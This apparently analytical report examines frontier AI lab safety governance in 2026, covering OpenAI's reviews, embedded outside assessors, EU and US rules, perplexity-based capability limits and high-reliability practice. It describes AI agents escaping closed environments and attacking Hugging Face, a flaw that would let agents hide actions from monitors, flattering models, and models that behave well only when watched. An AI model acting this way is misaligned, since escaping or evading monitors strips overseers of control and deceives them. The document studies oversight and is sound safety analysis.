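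OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It trains frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, under the oversight of a board committee. Because the group's review is optional, a hurried research team could end up reviewing its own argument. Requiring the group to review every case for the most capable models would prevent this, but would cause some delay.

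### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

An outsider has less reason to argue for approval. Outside testers usually get only a few days to examine a nearly finished model, so they learn little about how the company trained it. An embedded assessor works inside the company, with access to its internal systems and staff.

OpenAI tried outside assessment on a small scale between 21 July and 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring system. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has repaired the flaws that affected its product safeguards, but the two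 groups have not verified this.

Two visitors found in three weeks what OpenAI's own staff had apparently missed, which is a good argument for outside assessment. The public learned much less than OpenAI, which received a 61-page report while the groups agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the groups could not independently disclose what it had removed.

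On 12 September, Sam Altman matched Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, as thezvi describes.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
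| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second study, of the monitors, depends on agreeing its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some lessons |

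Depending on the task, assessors may see partly trained models, source code, training data, monitoring records and safety cases. Apollo's terms for publication are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how any removal affects its conclusions.

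Critics object mainly to the assessors' limited access to staff and information. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could discourage employees from reporting problems their managers have missed.

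The size of an approved list also matters. Suppose five of a lab's 1,000 relevant employees know about a fault. If assessors can talk freely to 50 of these employees chosen at random, they have about a 23% chance of reaching at least one of the five. A well-chosen 50 would work much better, while a list of people who know only the official version would be useless. The company draws up the list, so readers have to trust it to choose well.

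thezvi makes a more basic objection, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety promises. METR had wanted to examine internal incidents and to survey misalignment more broadly. Its agreed scope would probably not reveal why staff let a test continue after an alert, for example, which is a question about people rather than about a training run.

OpenAI told NPR that this kind of assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Some caution is reasonable, because AI companies fear that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. Four organisations are also better than one, because they are less likely to share the same blind spots.

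Conflicts of interest are harder to remove. An assessor that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back, and many people who can do this work might later want a job at a lab. The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That work may well make the models safer, but it does not give the public an independent judgement. A regulator or an industry fund could choose and pay the assessors instead, so that a lab could not replace a critical assessor with a more agreeable one.

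METR staff work inside Anthropic. In early November, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and the findings alarmed some people in the field. Anthropic restricts which subjects its employees may discuss with METR, whereas OpenAI lists the people to whom Apollo may talk. This matters because nobody knows in advance where a problem will turn up. Anthropic's employees can tell METR about a problem the company didn't anticipate, but at OpenAI the person who finds such a problem may not be on the list. However, Anthropic chooses the restricted subjects, and METR's report covered the speed of research rather than whether the company follows its own safety rules.

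### What the law requires

Labs can withdraw voluntary arrangements, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. European and American lawmakers have begun to make some of them compulsory.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to regulating safety culture directly. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring the managers, and independently checking that the system works. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Such a rule would have made it harder for OpenAI to leave its Superalignment team short of computing power.

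The code also asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture. Its examples include leaders who explain the company's safety framework to staff, freedom to challenge decisions, risk assessors with enough independence and suitable incentives, and an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. These match the mechanisms that matter in other industries, but a company could document many of them without practising them. A survey is also easy to influence if employees know a regulator will read the results. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

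California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a lab that breaks its own published rules may also break the law. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, enough to rent 100,000 chips for five hours at $2 per chip-hour. The fine alone is therefore unlikely to change a decision about a major training run. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because vague commitments are harder to break.

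Both sets of rules focus on models that reach customers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets those rules, applies its process to models the company has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. The model mainly responsible for the intrusion at Hugging Face was never released, so the framework would have covered it only through that exception.

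Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An audit can catch a company that has quietly stopped following its own procedures, but an incident can begin and end between annual visits. About ten weeks passed between the first escape attempt by OpenAI's agents in May and the discovery in July that they had attacked Hugging Face. An auditor could still reconstruct such events later if the company had kept unaltered records, which is one reason to combine audits with OpenAI's proposal for tamper-proof transcripts. The auditor would also need permission to examine training and internal use, since someone who checked only paperwork might have approved the Nimrod's safety case.

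### Limits that several labs share

If only one lab stops, it may lose customers and staff to labs that continue. OpenAI says it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. If every lab had to observe the same limits, each would lose less by being cautious.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that leading developers could agree to limit how fast the most advanced AI improves each year. OpenAI also thought the world would eventually need an international authority, modelled on the IAEA, that could inspect powerful AI systems and restrict their use. In a more modest proposal in September 2026, OpenAI asked the United States to lead work on shared technical standards, but said these would not automatically lead to licensing or compulsory reviews before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US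 To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman went further and proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which society could relax as safety methods improve. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes Altman and Brockman's aim of not "putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage". The same day, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight.

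OpenAI wants to base the thresholds largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. If it gave the *n* tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on intelligence would be a minimum perplexity.

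Labs split text into tokens differently, which makes perplexity hard to compare between them. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a probability of 2^(−400). If the first lab splits the passage into 100 tokens, its model's perplexity is 2⁴, or 16. If the second splits it into 130, its model's perplexity is about 8.4. Labs could correct for this by dividing the log-probability by the number of characters instead of tokens, but they would also have to agree on which text to use and make sure that no model had been trained on it.

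Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between labs and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A lab could therefore stay within the limit while reinforcement learning made its model much better at hacking, so OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests. The company has published its own models' perplexity over time, but outsiders cannot verify the figures, which come from its internal code.

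OpenAI has also left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. A lab near a threshold would have a strong reason to choose harder text or test a weaker version of its model. Honest labs might then suspect others of cheating and start cheating too. An agreement between a few American companies would not bind Chinese companies, and competition authorities may object when rivals agree to slow down.

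Inspectors would find computing power easier to check than perplexity, because large data centres are hard to hide and use a lot of electricity. In 2023, OpenAI suggested tracking computing power and electricity use. However, better methods let a lab build an equally capable model with fewer chips each year, so inspectors would have to keep lowering any limit on computing power. They would also need to know what the chips were doing, which would require the kind of access inside companies that OpenAI's assessors are still negotiating.

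## How far high-reliability practice fits AI research

Regulators and outside assessors could press a lab to work more like an airline or a nuclear power station. How much that would help depends on how closely AI research resembles the work of those organisations.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, thinks frontier labs already need to follow high-reliability practice. The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" on 3 October 2026, within days of his resignation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he had overseen the reports for 12 launches and helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework.

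Robinson wants enough redundancy that an ordinary human error cannot cause a disaster. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he gives the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box, a mistake other safeguards should catch. He also wants labs to draw on people who already know how to build such safeguards. In a passage thezvi quotes, he wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

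Robinson could have missed people with this kind of experience. If OpenAI had 4,000 employees, ten of them with such experience, and he had met 500 at random, he would still have had about a 26% chance of missing all ten. But he worked on the safety reports for 12 launches, so any such experts he never came across probably had little influence on those launches.

Joshua Achiam called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct". He thought the ways of organising safety work that had been enough for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. Achiam no longer worked at OpenAI, having announced his departure in July after almost nine years there, according to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026).

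OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and its pauses in August and September support that. But Robinson was complaining about everyday work. Pausing doesn't show that everyday work is reliable, just as grounding a fleet after a crash doesn't show that an airline maintains its planes well.

### Which conditions hold in a frontier lab

High-reliability organisations mostly run technology whose failures they understand, and this is partly true of AI labs. Many of the faults behind the incidents of 2026 would be familiar to any network engineer, such as an internet connection that two companies wrongly believed was closed, or a shared service with flaws that let agents take it over. The usual precautions should work in a lab almost unchanged. For example, staff can test every route out of an environment before a run and have a second person approve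 any change to a grader.

Nobody understands the models' behaviour nearly as well. Robinson thinks alignment, getting a model to do what people want, is a scientific problem rather than an engineering one, because researchers do not yet know how to solve it. A lab cannot write a checklist for a failure nobody has described, but it can still practise preoccupation with failure and reluctance to simplify, which depend on noticing and investigating surprises rather than on predicting what will go wrong.

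HROs also repeat the same operations many times. A carrier crew may land 150 aircraft on a busy day, while Robinson oversaw safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years. Even if all 12 had gone perfectly, the chance of disaster at each could plausibly have been as high as 22%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. Each launch also involved a different model, so the staff were not really repeating the same task.

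Smaller tasks come up much more often. Anthropic's first review of its hacking exercises covered 141,006 runs, enough for staff to develop a standard routine and measure how often it fails. But the tasks change as the models change. In a July memo to OpenAI's staff, Mark Chen wrote that the faster pace of training and releases had left the company with "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). At a faster pace, staff get more practice but have less time to learn from each attempt.

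Pilots prepare for rare emergencies in simulators. A lab could rehearse an agent's escape in the same way. Staff would have to cancel the agent's credentials, find every copy of the model and shut them all down within a time limit. In July, OpenAI found a copy of its research model still running six days after it had reported stopping all work with that family of models. A rehearsal might have shown that OpenAI's list of running copies was incomplete.

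Long service matters less than one might expect. Robinson was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees after three and a half years, about as long as most sailors stay on an aircraft carrier. Rapid growth could explain much of why so few OpenAI employees had been there longer. If a company doubles its staff every year and nobody leaves, only about 9% of its staff will have been there for at least three and a half years.

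Aircraft carriers cope with crew turnover because new sailors arrive with naval training and work alongside long-serving petty officers. A new safety researcher at an AI lab has no equivalent training, and the colleague who knew why a safeguard existed may have left. The lab can partly make up for this by recording the reason for each safeguard and having people overlap with their successors for a few weeks. Deference to expertise may come more easily at an AI lab than in an older industry, because the person who knows most about a new training method may have joined last year.

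AI labs only weakly meet the last condition, a regulator and a public that punish accidents. In 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania to shut down because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, although there had been no accident. American AI labs have no such regulator. In September 2026, six technology companies promised the White House that they would "self-police", according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Jensen Huang, who heads one of the six, the chip company Nvidia, said that labs whose experiments had become unsafe should shut, and pointed to the civil and criminal liability they already face. But liability usually follows harm, and the regulator closed Peach Bottom before anyone was hurt.

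Without outside pressure, labs are more likely to keep cheap practices than expensive ones. A lab can test its networks and discuss near misses for very little money. Spare staff, unused computing power and long delays are easier to cut when a rival gets ahead, so these practices most need a regulator. Robinson told WBOI that the government could make redundancy an expectation.

### How long the change takes

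Raymond Arnold, a programmer at the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued in 2023 that labs planning to build dangerous AI should start becoming high-reliability organisations at once, because the change takes years. He relied partly on the example of Genesis Health System, an American hospital group that reported no serious safety events after nine years of effort, though he suspected its figures might be exaggerated.

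Genesis is weak evidence for how long a lab would need, since Nationwide Children's Hospital reported a large improvement within two years. But labs replace their models every few months, so even two years would span several generations of models. Arnold's advice that small companies should protect careful habits as they grow is easier to defend. In a company that doubles every year, half the staff at any time have been there for less than a year, and they learn what is normal from whoever sits near them.

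Arnold did not think every organisation needed to work this way. He thought his own could reasonably move fast and sometimes break its website, because little harm would follow. A lab could likewise let researchers experiment freely with small models that have no tools or network access, while applying strict rules to capable agents. Someone outside the project should decide which rules apply, because a researcher in a hurry has a reason to call her experiment harmless.

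David Manheim, who has written about AI safety culture, doubts that routines can build one when most of the risks do not fit them. An airline's checklists cover much of what can go wrong on a flight, so pilots who follow them every day practise a large part of safety. But staff at an AI lab could complete a checklist that covers only familiar faults and wrongly conclude that the work is safe.

Routines could have prevented some of the failures of 2026, since a simple test would have found Anthropic's open connection. This is a reason not to dismiss routines, but it does not refute Manheim, because labs have probably found only the failures they know how to look for so far. A useful routine would therefore also include asking staff what had surprised them and giving somebody time to investigate the answers.

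Even a lab that works hard on its culture may succeed only in some parts of the organisation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks Anthropic makes a considerable effort and that its technical staff show a greater sense of responsibility than those at other labs. But he has met people there who expect to muddle through because they think they run things better than their rivals. These are one writer's impressions, though the flight deck and navigation bridge of the USS Enterprise differed in a similar way.

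### Is trial and error still acceptable?

Robinson disagrees most sharply with OpenAI over what the company calls iterative deployment, which means releasing models early, watching how people use them and improving the safeguards as problems appear. He thinks this worked well for chatbots but is too dangerous for agents that act on real networks. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing in scale.

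This is also where OpenAI's approach differs most from an HRO's. La Porte and Consolini described organisations that avoid learning by trial and error because the harm from a major failure would outweigh the value of the lesson. A nuclear power station, for example, does not wait for an accident to find out whether its emergency cooling works.

The best argument for iterative deployment is that testers cannot foresee everything millions of people will do with a model. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI needs to see its technology in the real world to develop it further. He was talking mainly about making models more useful, but safeguards can improve in the same way. Frequent releases also make each step smaller, so a lab may discover a problem while the model is still too weak to do much harm.

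Aviation learned a great deal from crashes. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon called iterative deployment "a massive success", and argued that if it has now become too dangerous, the company learned this by practising it. This is a fair defence of past deployments, but not a reason to continue if the company has learned that the practice is now too dangerous.

Miles Brundage, the former head of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, regrets having helped to spread the idea. He accepts that some things can only be learned from experience, but he objects to releasing a model with known flaws when this speeds up the release and teaches the company nothing new. He also thinks people took the term as permission to be sloppy.

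An episode from April 2025 supports both sides. OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. The company withdrew the update within days, so releasing it did expose the fault quickly. But some of OpenAI's expert testers had already said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway because trial users liked it. OpenAI might have found the fault without exposing the public to it if it had paid more attention to its own testers.

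Whether a lab should release a model to learn from it depends on how much harm a failure would do. Suppose a release teaches the lab enough to prevent $10 million of later harm, and has a 5% chance of causing a serious failure. If the failure would cost $20 million, the expected cost is $1 million and the release is worthwhile. If a more capable model has the same 5% chance of failure but could do $1 billion of damage, the expected cost is $50 million, and the release is worthwhile only if the lab can get the chance of failure below 1%. This example leaves out the benefits to customers, which would justify taking more risk, and it assumes the lab pays for harm to other people, which it often does not.

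A lab can release a model gradually, rather than giving it to everyone at once or keeping it in the lab until it seems perfect. Drug companies usually try a new medicine on a few dozen volunteers before they give it to thousands of patients, and they decide in advance what would make them stop. A lab could similarly offer an agent to a few customers first, with narrow permissions and a quick way to withdraw it.

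Measures that apply only at release would not have prevented the intrusion at Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible was never released. A lab that delays a release but lets its own staff use the model with fewer safeguards may only move the risk inside the company. The rule about known flaws is therefore just as useful for internal work. An agent known to break out of its environment should not run in one with an unrepaired security flaw.

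### When the team includes AI

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued in 2018 that when an organisation uses AI for dangerous work, the people and the AI must together function as a high-reliability organisation. One of his examples was South Wales Police's trial of face recognition at 15 public events. The system found 234 people the police wanted to arrest but also gave 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alerts were wrong. Officers may ignore a real alert if they get used to false ones, or detain innocent people if they trust every alert. Improving the software solves only part of this problem, so Dietterich thought organisations should not use AI where they could not make the people and the AI reliable together.

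His argument applies directly to OpenAI's new monitoring system, in which AI investigators examine suspicious behaviour before any person sees it. He wanted AI systems to estimate their own uncertainty and to help people notice anomalies and near misses. An AI investigator could report how sure it was and pass doubtful cases to a person instead of closing them. Staff would also need practice in disagreeing with it. Airlines began to train junior pilots to challenge their captains after crashes in which somebody in the cockpit had noticed the problem but not persisted in raising it. An engineer may find it just as hard to overrule software that is usually right.

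Mowshowitz thinks even excellent conventional practice would not be enough for AI that is more capable than people. In his view, Robinson is asking for what labs needed six months ago, not what they will need in six months. Aircraft parts do not search for gaps in an inspection, as such an AI might. Three independent checks may let through one ordinary error in 1,000. An agent that made 10,000 attempts to escape would then get past them about ten times, or more often if it learned from its failures.

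Conventional practice is also worth having on the same figures, because at least one check would catch the agent's first attempt 99.9% of the time. The lab would almost certainly get a warning before the agent succeeded. The warning helps only if staff notice it, understand it and stop the agent from trying again. OpenAI had several weeks of such warnings in 2026.

Robinson and Mowshowitz disagree less than their argument suggests. Robinson told WBOI that a model might become better at escaping its container than people are at keeping it in, and that people would then have to rely on it wanting to do the right thing. He therefore wants labs to develop the science of alignment before they build much more capable models. Mowshowitz considers Robinson's proposals far better than what labs do now.

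### A weekly near-miss review

A lab could start with one of the less demanding high-reliability practices, a weekly meeting about near misses in its training runs. In one hypothetical design, any employee can submit a report, and the monitoring system adds every alert that staff have confirmed. Reports cover any event in which a safeguard failed or somebody skipped one, even if no harm followed. Each report is under a page long and lists the safeguards that still worked, so attendees can judge how close the event came to causing harm.

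The meeting includes an engineer who runs the training system, a security specialist, someone who studies how models behave, and a different researcher each month. The person in charge comes from outside the research teams and can pause a run without anyone else's agreement. A research manager may appeal to the chief executive, but the run stays paused until the chief executive answers.

| Report | What still worked | Decision |
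|---|---|---|
| An agent reached the internet from a closed environment | A monitor noticed a day later | Pause similar runs until somebody can explain the route, and search other environments for it |
| A grader received the chain of thought in 200 samples | Nothing; a researcher noticed by chance | Discard the affected training and scan earlier runs |
| A team skipped its review of 12 environments to start on time | An automatic check | Review them within two days, and find out why time ran out |
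| Staff dismissed three alerts about agents writing to a shared folder | Nobody knows | Reopen all three and look for messages between agents |

Every decision has a named owner and a date, and the person who made the report gets a reply. All staff receive a one-page account each week, so a team that has seen something odd can learn that others have seen it too. Members judge each event against the lab's original standard rather than last week's events, to avoid repeating what happened with the shuttle's seals.

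If 60 reports arrive in a week and the meeting lasts 90 minutes, there is time to discuss 18 of them for five minutes each. Whoever chooses those 18 will sometimes choose badly, so a person from another team could recheck ten of the remaining 42 at random. A serious report among the 42 would then have about a 24% chance of a second look. If the same fault produced a report every week and each was passed over, the chance that at least one would be rechecked within four weeks would be 66%. Random rechecks are therefore better at finding recurring problems than ones that happen once.

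If OpenAI had held such a meeting every Friday, there would have been seven, starting on 29 May, between a team noticing agents reaching the internet and the start of the break-in at Hugging Face on 11 July. The members would have had time to ask whether other agents could get out the same way and to assign someone to find out. They might still have reached the wrong answer, as the staff who repaired the software in early July did.

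A weekly meeting is too slow for emergencies. After the alert of 27 June, the next meeting would have been on 3 July, a day before the agents' traffic brought down the software service, so on-call staff would still need the power to stop a run at once. The meeting would also have missed Anthropic's open connection, because nobody knew of anything to report, and it would miss whatever employees were afraid to write down. If everyone at the meeting believed that a network was closed, they might dismiss a report that it was open.

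The meeting could also become a formality. If it has not delayed a run or changed a procedure in six months, the lab should submit an invented but realistic report to see how members respond. Members should also investigate any sudden fall in reports. It could mean that training has become safer, that staff have stopped reporting, or that a model has learned to behave well only when it is monitored.
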